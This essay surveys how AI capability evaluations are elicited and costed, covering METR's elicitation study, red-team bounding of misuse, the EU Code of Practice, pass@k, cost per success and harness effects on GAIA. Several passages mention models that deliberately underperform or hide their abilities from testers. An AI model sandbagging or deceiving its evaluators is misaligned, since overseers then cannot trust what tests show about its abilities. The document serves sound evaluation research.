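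The right margin depends on the decision. A developer that plans to publish the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by others, while one that plans to train a larger model has to allow for the effect of scale. METR proposed only one threshold, a horizon of one hour, which it called very conservative. It thought a model below that threshold was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale.

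### How much elicitation added in METR's study

METR also tried to measure how large the margin should be. For its 2024 study of post-training enhancements, it assembled 195 tasks, including repairing servers, answering research questions and making rough numerical estimates. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in four harnesses, with 500,000 tokens allowed per task. The simplest harness could only run shell commands and Python. The most elaborate added a browser, file editing and image input, and generated eight possible actions at every step. A second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings of actions, chose one of the eight.

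In the simplest harness, the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions completed 5% of the tasks, and the version released in June 2023 completed 30%. This gain was about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate harness. METR's own improvements raised GPT-4's score from 30% to 38%, a gain that was not statistically significant.

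METR concluded that testers should fine-tune a model for basic agency before evaluating it, and that further large gains are not easy to get once this has been done competently. The evidence for the first conclusion is fairly good, though METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and may have exaggerated the gap. The evidence for the second is much weaker, and METR called that conclusion tentative. Each of the two scores has a margin of error of six points, so if the errors are independent, the true gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service, did not train it on human demonstrations, and used tasks that had little to do with dangerous abilities. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

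The 29-point gap that Pimpale and colleagues found a year later supports this caution. The two results are not directly comparable, because the models and tasks differ and public competition on SWE-bench encourages developers to tailor harnesses to it. But METR's eight points would have been too small a margin for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench. More work on a harness doesn't always help, either, as two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

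### Bounding a person or bounding the model

The concern so far has been that someone might get more out of a model than the testers did. A model might also do something in use that it did not do in the test, even if nobody is trying to make it dangerous. Joshua Clymer separates these two cases in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on how far a human adversary could push a model towards dangerous performance, for example by building a harness or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on how dangerously the model might perform if something it encounters in deployment triggers that performance.

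Elicitation for misuse by people and elicitation for misbehavior by the model itself both use prompting, harnesses and fine-tuning, but they need different stand-ins. To test for misuse, a developer hires a red team, a group of people who play the attacker. To test for misbehavior, the developer builds a version of the model that behaves at least as badly as the real one plausibly could, allowing for the possibility that the real one deliberately did poorly in the test. Success at the first kind of elicitation doesn't guarantee success at the second, because even a red team more skilled than any likely criminal may miss a model that hides what it can do.

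Clymer argues that when the model and its surroundings stay fixed, judging human-bounding elicitation only requires comparing the labour and skill of the red team with those of the attackers. He imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team has more people than all the likely attackers combined, and each member is probably more skilled. If the team can't make the model dangerous, the terrorists probably can't either. The team is much less capable than the whole community of people who work on open models, but a lone attacker gets only what that community publishes, and the red team can read the same publications.

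This comparison is sensible, and outsiders can check it. It works less well for an intelligence agency, which could outnumber the contractors and would not publish its methods. Comparing headcounts can also be misleading if the red team has to divide its time among dozens of threats while each attacker concentrates on one. The testers also need the right skills, since 100 good programmers are a poor substitute for one experienced virologist.

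### What the European Code requires

European rules now contain a version of this view. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice that describes one way to fulfil these duties, or show that they comply in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission would begin enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026.

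The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines elicitation as technical work that systematically enhances a model so that testers can measure the full range of what "can likely be attained". Developers who sign must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must minimise the risk that tests bring out too little of the model's capability and the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Its examples of elicitation include fine-tuning, prompting, and changing the amount of computation, the harness and the tools.

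The Code also sets two minimum standards for elicitation. It must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, and it must match the way the model will be used, including any harness and tools that the developer plans for it or knows others already use with similar models. The European Commission cites this passage as covering the use of models in agents. A developer that tests a model only as a chatbot and then sells it as a coding agent would fall short of the second standard even if nobody misused the model.

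Under the Code, testers should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and enough engineering support to fix software bugs and refusals that would artificially lower the score. METR would call these spurious failures. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers to add a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation, improvements after the test, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be. Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

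Developers must update this report at least every six months for their most capable models. One exception is for models whose capabilities have not changed, but a developer may not know whether better methods have raised a model's capabilities until it tests again. A separate clause partly addresses this problem by requiring an update when new developments suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.

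In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared these requirements with what eight developers had reported about their leading models. The reported measures included flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Scoring over five attempts usually counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. This is a reasonable model of an attacker who can check the answers, but it overstates the danger from one who can't tell which of the five is right.

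### A lower bound, and what to do about it

The testers' best score is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Changing two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Trying harder raises the bound but can't show that no higher score is possible, and a method published next year may get more out of a model that the testers cleared today.

Unlimited effort creates the opposite problem. If the set-up *e* may contain anything, an engineer can write a program that does the whole job and only needs the model to start it. Every model then scores 100%, and the score measures only the engineer's work. Less extreme versions are common in harnesses that engineers have refined for months on one kind of task. Some of this help belongs in a safety test, because a skilled attacker would supply it too. But the result no longer shows what the model contributes, and a developer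 that treats it as the model's own ability may hold back a harmless product. This is one reason METR wanted its protocol to avoid excessive caution.

One reply to the lower-bound problem is to forecast what better methods will achieve. Pimpale and colleagues used a model's release date to predict its rating in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers, and then used the rating to predict its benchmark score. For January 2026, they forecast 54% on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 87% with the best public methods. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the gap was much smaller, with forecasts of 55% and 66%. They suspected that people had put far less effort into Cybench so far. If so, the 66% reflects that lack of effort more than what a determined attacker could achieve. Relying on public results is a serious weakness for safety purposes, because people who build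 good harnesses for crime are unlikely to post their results on a leaderboard. The forecasts also did not account for large increases in computation at the time of use, and Pimpale and colleagues had checked their method only on older benchmarks that did not involve agents.

Repeated testing relies less on prediction. Redwood Research proposes rerunning the evaluation as harnesses and training methods improve, so that each result has to hold only until the next test. This works if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can restrict access when a later test turns out badly. Once the weights are public, the developer can't take the copies back, even if a new test reveals a danger. Open models therefore need a larger margin from the start, but there is little evidence for how large it should be. METR's study covered only two families of models and a few techniques. Better evidence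 would be a record of how much past models' scores rose in the year or two after their tests, which METR proposed to collect by checking its projections against later results.

The most convincing reply is to match the effort to a named actor. The testers must then provide the help that this actor could supply, but may leave out help that the actor couldn't. The AI Security Institute, which has its own checklist for elicitation, also uses these experiments to model threat actors. But "a skilled criminal" is too vague to match. The Code is more specific when it deals with protecting the weights from theft, where it describes a non-state attacker as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It gives no such figures for the people whose elicitation abilities the testers must match.

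If testers adopted that description, a month of work by three people would not be enough to clear a model, unless their better access to the model made up for the difference. The Code's 20 business days look short compared with an attacker's several months. To defend a negative result, testers would have to report how many people worked on the elicitation, for how long, with what expertise and at what cost.

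## The view that a score should carry its cost

Positive results are also hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into them. Suppose one agent fixes 80 bugs out of 100 at $1 a bug, while another fixes 82 at $50 a bug. The scores are almost equal, but the second agent costs 50 times as much per bug, which would matter to almost any buyer. Because more spending usually raises the score, some researchers want testers to publish a curve of performance against cost instead of a single number.

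In the notation used above, the curve for a model *m* gives the best score that any set-up *e* reaches within a budget *B*:

C(*m*, *B*) = max S(*m*, *e*) over all *e* that cost at most *B*

This curve can't fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget still allows every cheaper set-up. But an expensive set-up can do worse than a cheap one, as the Standard harness did on ARC-AGI-3. Readers can compare two models' curves at the same budget, or look at the high-budget end if they are worried about a wealthy attacker.

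### Simple retries and elaborate agents

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made an early case for this view with an experiment on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They reran three elaborate agents that debug their code, reflect on their mistakes or explore alternative solutions, and compared them with much simpler ones. The simple agents ran each program on the problem's example tests and tried again if it failed. One of them, "warming", called the same model up to five times and gradually raised the temperature to vary the answers. Another, "escalation", started with a small, cheap model and moved to larger ones only after a failure.

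Warming was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more than warming, and the third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about good design, because otherwise they may attribute a gain to reflection or debugging that plain retrying would have produced. Their argument is convincing for HumanEval, where an agent can use the example tests to decide when to stop. They left open whether reflection helps on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

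They also plotted each agent's accuracy against its cost. An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent, or mix of agents, is both cheaper and more accurate. A user who sends 30% of the tasks to agent A and 70% to agent B gets the weighted average of their costs and accuracies, so an agent below the line between A and B isn't worth using, because some mix of the two is more accurate at the same cost. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) applies the same method to newer systems and finds that, on average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark are on its frontier.

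### Scores that are still rising

Another kind of curve follows one agent as its budget grows. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, in one plain harness with far more tokens than usual. The harness compacted long records and let the agent submit answers repeatedly. For each attempt, they noted the token count at which it first reached its final score, so one long run also gives a result for every smaller budget. (An agent that knew it had less to spend might have worked differently.) The gains from going beyond the usual budgets, averaged over the models, were uneven:

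| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

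The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely from model to model. Published tests on the two software benchmarks already allow millions of tokens, so the small gains there don't mean that tokens are unimportant. The team works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

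AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on its cybersecurity tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. If a doubling adds three points, nine more points require eight times the tokens. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost only around $10, so a low limit is hard to justify in a safety test.

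Some models' scores are still rising when the test reaches its token limit. McFadyen and colleagues call the remaining growth weak if the last doubling of the budget added less than about 0.3 points. By that standard, all ten models in their data on narrow cybersecurity tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. The limit also affects the apparent speed of progress, since newer models gain more from large budgets. For models released over the past year, AISI finds that the upward trend in the length of cyber task they can handle is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

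### Thirty-two patches and a checker

A tester can also spend more by running the agent several times on the same task. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one success is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

An agent that repairs the missing page of search results 5% of the time has a pass@32 of 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%. That is the chance that at least one of 32 patches is correct, but the user still has to find it. The system succeeds 81% of the time if a reliable test picks out the correct patch, but only 5% of the time if the user picks at random, the same as with one attempt. The test accounts for the 76-point difference, so the description of the system should include it.

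Choosing one of 32 answers can supply up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An agent that chooses by running the project's own tests gets that information itself. If the choice is made with the benchmark's hidden tests, the information comes from somebody who already knows the answer, and a user with a new bug won't have it.

Most real checkers make mistakes. Suppose the tests accept every correct patch but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the agent submits the first patch that passes. The probability that this patch is correct is

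*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With *p* and *f* both at 5%, this is 51%, and no number of further attempts can raise it.

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a perfect checker raises an agent's score. In one condition, the agent learned whether each answer was correct. In the other, it learned only that the harness had saved the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, where an agent can run code to check its own work, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without.

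Even the condition without feedback relied on a checker, because McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if any of its submissions, up to 999, was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, and a patient asking for advice has no grader to pick out the good one.

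### Attempts that fail together

The formula for pass@*k* also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If an agent always solves 5% of the tasks and never solves the rest, its average success rate and its pass@32 are both 5%. Real agents fall between these two extremes. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4* that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of 48 hard mathematics problems in each of two runs. If the attempts had been independent, with a one-in-eight chance on every problem, the two runs would together have solved about 11 different problems. They solved 8, because four problems were solved in both runs. So a tester can't calculate pass@32 from an average score and has to estimate the chance of success for each task.

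The tokens used to retry from scratch could also be spent on improving a single patch. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open coding agents and found both approaches. Agentless writes 20 patches by default, without using the failure of one to improve another, and submits the one that wins a majority vote. Voting needs no tests, but it works only if the correct patch turns up more often than any particular wrong one. OpenHands, Codex and four other agents instead refine one patch, reading the error message after each failed test and revising the patch. SWE-agent can combine the two by making several complete attempts, each with its own corrections, and having a reviewing model choose among them.

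An agent that writes 40 mediocre patches and selects the best may outscore one that writes a better patch by refining it carefully. Rombaut therefore wants single-attempt and multi-attempt scores reported separately. This seems right, because a buyer without a good way to check patches will get only the single-attempt performance.

Rombaut ran no benchmarks, but McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but the average on SWE-Bench Pro rose only from 67% to 70%. A coding agent needs many steps before it has anything worth submitting, so a tenth of the budget may be too little. Newer models generally gained less from the split, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath. In all of these figures, a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded,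 so a user with no way to check which attempt was correct would gain less.

### One-off and per-task costs

Some costs recur with every task, while others come only once, such as fine-tuning or a month of work on the prompt. Let *F* be the one-off cost, *c* the cost per task, *N* the number of tasks and *p* the probability of success on each. The total bill is *F* + *cN*, and the agent succeeds about *pN* times, so

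cost per success = (*F*/*N* + *c*) / *p*

Suppose preparation costs *F* = $12,000, each task costs *c* = $2 to run, and the agent succeeds on a fraction *p* = 0.5 of tasks. Each success then costs $244 over 100 tasks, nearly all of it for preparation, but $4.24 over 100,000 tasks. If the agent would succeed on 25% of tasks without the preparation, also at $2 per task, each success would cost $8 at any volume. The preparation would therefore pay for itself from 6,000 tasks onward.

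Kapoor and colleagues found a break-even point of this kind for an agent that answers questions from Wikipedia. They had a program search for worked examples that kept accuracy high and the prompt short. Compared with a standard way of choosing examples, this cut the cost per task by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3-70B at similar accuracy. The savings covered the cost of the search after 1,350 tasks.

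The formula leaves out the cost of checking which results succeeded. If checking each patch takes $10 of an engineer's time, the cost per success at 100,000 tasks rises from $4.24 to $24.24. A reliable automatic test makes search much cheaper. Suppose each attempt costs $2 and has a 5% chance of success. An agent that stops at the first patch to pass the test pays $2/0.05 = $40 per success on average. Without a test, an agent that makes 32 attempts and picks one at random pays $64 for a 5% chance of success, or $1,280 per success.

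AISI recommends cost per success, a measure proposed by its partner Irregular, as a guide to how many tokens to allow. This cost is high when the token limit is low, because the agent rarely succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again as the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. A buyer can sensibly set the limit where cost per success is lowest, but a safety tester should set it higher, because an attacker may be willing to pay well above that minimum.

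### Open problems with a price

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 conjectures for their interest and difficulty. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. The agent had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checked the result. Nobody knew the answers in August 2026, so there was no answer key. Anyone can run the same checker, so a solution found in only one of several attempts is still useful to a mathematician.

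GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems within the limits, and the other four models solved none. At $300 an attempt and a 3% success rate, a solution costs about $10,000. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. The results across all attempts were:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
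| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | none |

Astra solved five problems in all, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, so the three extra problems cost about $200,000 more. Epoch does not treat the five as a score because the budgets, set-ups and numbers of attempts differed. The table suggests that the benchmark score of 2 of 68 wasn't luck, since every attempt on problems 74 and 126 succeeded for less than $300. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so the larger budget per attempt probably mattered more than the extra attempts.

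If all 192 attempts in the table had been equally likely to succeed, the 14 successes would have covered about a dozen problems instead of five. The cost of another solution therefore depends heavily on which problem comes next. That cost also includes writing the proof in Lean, which can take an enormous amount of work. For an earlier Erdős problem, an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model became 1.2 million lines of Lean.

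By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by anyone, many in an OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch keeps these outside solutions separate from its scores. Nobody can place them on a cost curve without knowing the budget and the number of failed attempts.

### Prices, units and labour

Critics of cost reporting can point out that prices change from month to month, and on FrontierMath Erdős the choice of prices affected a model's score. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time of the test, so Epoch metered the model at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved three problems within the limit at those prices, but its own prices turned out to be about twice as high. At Astra's prices, one of the solutions cost $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom removed it from the score.

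Kapoor and colleagues suggest publishing input and output token counts alongside the dollar cost, so that anyone can recalculate the cost later. Adamczewski and Bloom made their correction from token counts. The correction was imperfect because the agent could see its remaining budget, calculated at the wrong prices, and paced its work accordingly.

Token counts can't simply replace dollar costs, since a token from one model may cost far more than a token from another. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier of accuracy and token use in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollar cost in only one. Kapoor and colleagues accept that researchers comparing models across years may prefer a measure of computation, which doesn't change with market prices, but a buyer needs the current price.

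Dollars, hours and information also have no common unit, but testers can list each cost separately: dollars, hours of running time, hours of human work and bits of task-specific help. One result is clearly better than another if it is no worse on the score or any cost, and better on at least one of them. An agent that scores 60% for $5 in two hours beats one that scores 55% for $8 in three hours, if neither had human help. If the second agent scored 70%, the choice would depend on whether ten more points are worth an extra $3 and an extra hour to the reader.

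The drawback is that clear winners become rarer as more resources are listed, because an agent that uses the least of just one resource can't be beaten on every measure. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) keeps the comparisons simple by drawing one frontier for performance against cost and another for performance against time. Only some of the efficient agents are on both frontiers.

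A list of costs can't include labour that nobody recorded. Kapoor and colleagues describe STeP, an agent that scored 35.8% on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, more than double the best of the benchmark's original agents. Its developers had written procedures for specific tasks, such as what to add to the end of a web address to reach a user's profile. The cost of running STeP doesn't include the hours they spent writing these procedures.

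The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a similar figure from OpenAI, roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the ten solutions. This doesn't cover the time of the people who then used the model to turn the arguments into manuscripts. The token cost is $200 a problem, a fiftieth of Epoch's $10,000, but Epoch's figure includes the failed attempts and the Lean proofs. To make the two comparable, OpenAI would have to state how many problems it tried and how many hours its mathematicians worked, and someone has to log those hours during the work.

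## How much of a score comes from tools, memory and the harness

Testers can itemize the resources they used to get a score, but it is harder to divide the score among the things that produced it. Suppose an agent fixes 20% of a set of bugs in a bare harness. With a code-search tool it fixes 30%, with notes from earlier sessions instead it fixes 25%, and with both it fixes 60%.

The tool raises the score by 10 points (from 20% to 30%) if the developer adds it before the memory, and by 35 points (from 25% to 60%) if the developer adds it after. The memory likewise adds 5 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second.

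Researchers often use ablation, which means removing one component from the full agent and rerunning the test. In this example, ablation credits the tool with 35 points and the memory with 30, or 65 in total, although the two together added only 40. Adding each component separately to the bare agent credits them with only 15. The other 25 points are an interaction, which appears only when the agent has both components:

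60 − 30 − 25 + 20 = 25

Perhaps the notes record which searches found similar faults, and this is of little use to an agent that can't search.

### Shapley shares

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain, averages each component's contribution over every order in which a developer could add the components. With two components there are two orders:

tool: (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5

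memory: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5

Each component's share is its effect on the bare agent plus half of the interaction. These shares add up to the full 40 points, unlike those from either of the simpler methods.

But a Shapley share doesn't predict how much the score will change if somebody changes the agent. The tool's share is 22.5 points, but removing it from the full agent lowers the score by 35, and adding it to the bare agent raises the score by 10.

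The model didn't necessarily earn the remaining 20 points either. Since the tool and the notes fix nothing without a model, we could use the same four test results to count the model as a third component and average each component's contribution over all six orders of adding them. The model then gets 35.8 points, the tool 13.3 and the memory 10.8. The percentage of an agent's success due to its model therefore depends on the rule for dividing the interactions among the components, and the test results don't determine which rule to use.

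### When more components make an agent worse

The calculation needs a score for every combination, so each extra component doubles the number of tests. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, ran all 32 combinations of five components on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Each component was a block of text in the prompt. The memory block, for example, told the model to keep track of the facts it had confirmed. One benchmark was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, scored by word overlap with the correct answer. The other was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The Shapley shares, in points out of 100, were:

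| Component | HotpotQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +17.7 | +19.4 |
| Structured reasoning (a set format for each step) | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| Reflection | +0.4 | +6.5 |
| Memory | −1.6 | +1.5 |
| Planning | −2.9 | −5.7 |

On HotpotQA, the full agent scored about 16 points higher than the bare one. The tool's share is larger than this entire gain because planning and memory have negative shares. Liu says the tool captures 70% of the value, but this figure comes from adding up the shares without their minus signs.

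The tool's share is also inflated, because the block that describes the tools contains the command for submitting an answer. Agents without that block had no proper way to submit one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the shares add up to 24 points, which is the full agent's score, so the bare agent must have scored zero. The model could probably solve some of the problems but couldn't submit its answers. Liu acknowledges this confound.

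On both benchmarks, an agent with fewer components outscored the agent with all five. On HotpotQA, the full agent averaged 17.7 over ten repetitions, against 23.3 for the agent with only the tool block. On GSM8K, it scored 24%, against 43% for an agent with tools, structured reasoning and reflection. The best of 31 smaller combinations will often beat the full agent just by luck. The ten repetitions reduce this risk somewhat on HotpotQA, where the difference was still just significant after excluding the run in which Liu first saw it. The GSM8K result comes from a single run of 100 questions.

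Some components helped or hurt depending on what else was in the prompt. On HotpotQA, structured reasoning lowered the score by 7 points when Liu added it to the tool block alone, but raised it by 9 when the prompt also contained planning and reflection. Liu concludes that developers can't find the best combination by adding one component at a time. As an example, Liu says that every single addition to the tool block lowered the score on GSM8K. But in Liu's table, adding reflection raised the GSM8K score from 22% to 33%, and then adding structured reasoning raised it to 43%. That was the best result, so adding one component at a time would have found the best combination on GSM8K.

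The interference seems to weaken in stronger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, adding reflection to the tool block raised the HotpotQA score by 7 points, whereas with the smaller model it lowered the score by 7. The full 70B agent still scored 7 points below the best combination, though this could be chance. With Claude Haiku 4.5, all eight combinations that Liu tried scored between 39.5 and 39.8. But Liu allowed at most four reasoning steps per question, which leaves an agent little to plan or remember, so these results don't show that planning and memory are useless to a strong model.

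### Three harnesses on GAIA

Developers usually adopt a whole harness rather than choose components one at a time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compares three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In ReAct, the standard loop, the model alternates between reasoning and calling tools. Planner-Actor-Rater has one role that plans, one that acts, and one that checks the answer and can ask for more work. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a plan without access to tools, then carries it out from a fresh prompt.

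Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. Five models each attempted 53 easier questions (Level 1) and 86 harder ones (Level 2), three times per question in every harness. The table gives the percentage correct on Level 2, counting interrupted runs as wrong. The last column gives the gap without the runs that a particular software error interrupted.

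| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor | Largest gap | Gap without error runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 6 | 6 |

In Starace's headline result, the choice of harness alone changed Opus's accuracy by as much as 28 points (last column). This result needs two qualifications.

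Of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level, 15 were missing some runs, all of them with Anthropic's models. Most of the missing runs ended after Anthropic's service returned an error code that the software didn't recognise. Starace reports the results in three ways, and the gap for Opus is 28 points only when the missing runs are left out. It is 14 points when they count as wrong, and close to that when the comparison uses only questions that every combination of model and harness completed at least once.

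Leaving the runs out could bias the comparison, because the errors did not occur at random. Starace traces them to runs in which the harness had compacted the record and removed earlier web addresses. Those were presumably long runs, perhaps on hard questions. The gap is 14 points if all 43 of the affected Opus runs in Planner-Actor-Rater would have failed anyway, and 31 points if all of them would have succeeded.

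The ReAct harness also had different tools from the other two. It had a web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. Any gap between ReAct and the others therefore combines the effects of the loop and the tools, as Starace acknowledges.

Only Planner-Actor-Rater and planner-then-executor had the same tools, and the comparison between them is the study's strongest evidence. On Level 2, Haiku scored 20 points lower with planner-then-executor than with Planner-Actor-Rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. On Level 1, where few of Haiku's runs were missing, Haiku scored 46% with Planner-Actor-Rater and 23% with planner-then-executor. This confirms Starace's registered prediction that at least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more on Level 1.

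### The prediction about stronger models

Starace also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but rejected the prediction after testing it. With error runs excluded, the three Claude models followed the predicted pattern on Level 1, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the harness. Starace warns that elicitation may not become less important as models improve.

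The warning is reasonable, but the rejection relies heavily on the ReAct harness, which has different tools. Between the two harnesses with the same tools, the Level 2 gap was 20 points for Haiku, 2 for Sonnet, 4 for Opus, 11 for Gemini and 4 for GPT-5.5. Haiku, the weakest model, was again the most sensitive, although Gemini, one of the strongest, came second. The effect of a harness clearly varies from model to model, but the data don't show that it grows or shrinks with ability.

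Two other predictions also fell short. On Level 2, Planner-Actor-Rater clearly beat ReAct only with the Claude models, and planning in advance didn't help on questions with attached files. Starace had intended to test the models with their reasoning modes on, but switched these off to control costs. The gaps may be different with reasoning on.

### Why other studies find almost no effect

In some studies, the harness accounts for almost none of the variation in results. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight scientific domains. The model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance and the harness for 1.5%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a revised coding benchmark, tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the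 variance in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

Much of the disagreement arises because a harness can change scores a lot yet explain little of the variance between single runs. Suppose an agent solves 45% of tasks in one harness and 55% in another. Each run either succeeds or fails, so with an overall success rate of *p* = 0.5, the variance of single runs is *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25. Each harness's average is 0.05 from the overall average, so the harness contributes a variance of 0.05² = 0.0025. This is only 1% of the total, though most buyers would care about a 10-point gap. Even the gap between 56% and 84% that Starace reports for Opus would explain only about 9% of the variance.

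Variance also exaggerates the contrast between models and harnesses because it squares the differences. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model's share of the variance is nine times the harness's share, but the typical difference between models is only about three times the typical difference between harnesses.

A harness can also have large effects on individual models that cancel out in the average. On Level 2 of GAIA, Planner-Actor-Rater averaged 65.5% over the five models and planner-then-executor averaged 63.2%. The averages differ by only about 2 points, even though Haiku lost 20 points and Gemini gained 11. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, accounts for such effects by counting the interaction between model and harness as part of the harness's share.

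In Starace's results, the model accounts for 89% of the variance among the 15 scores in the table above, the harness for 4% and the interaction for 7%, so the harness's share is 4% or 11% depending on the definition. Dropping Haiku, by far the weakest model, changes the split to 75%, 17% and 8%, even though the harnesses are the same. A variance share depends on which models and harnesses a study tests, and a study with very unequal models will find that the model matters most.

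Ríos-García and colleagues tested models ranging from GPT-4o, from August 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, but only two harnesses, ReAct and a similar loop with structured tool calls. They also estimated reasoning ability separately for each model in each domain, so the 41.4% includes differences in how well a model copes with particular domains. Their results are good evidence that choosing between two simple loops matters little. Ríos-García and colleagues also conclude that harness engineering alone can't fix the faults they found in the agents' reasoning, such as ignoring evidence in 68% of the runs. Testing two simple loops isn't enough to show that, although giving the agents parts of earlier successful runs didn't fix those faults either.

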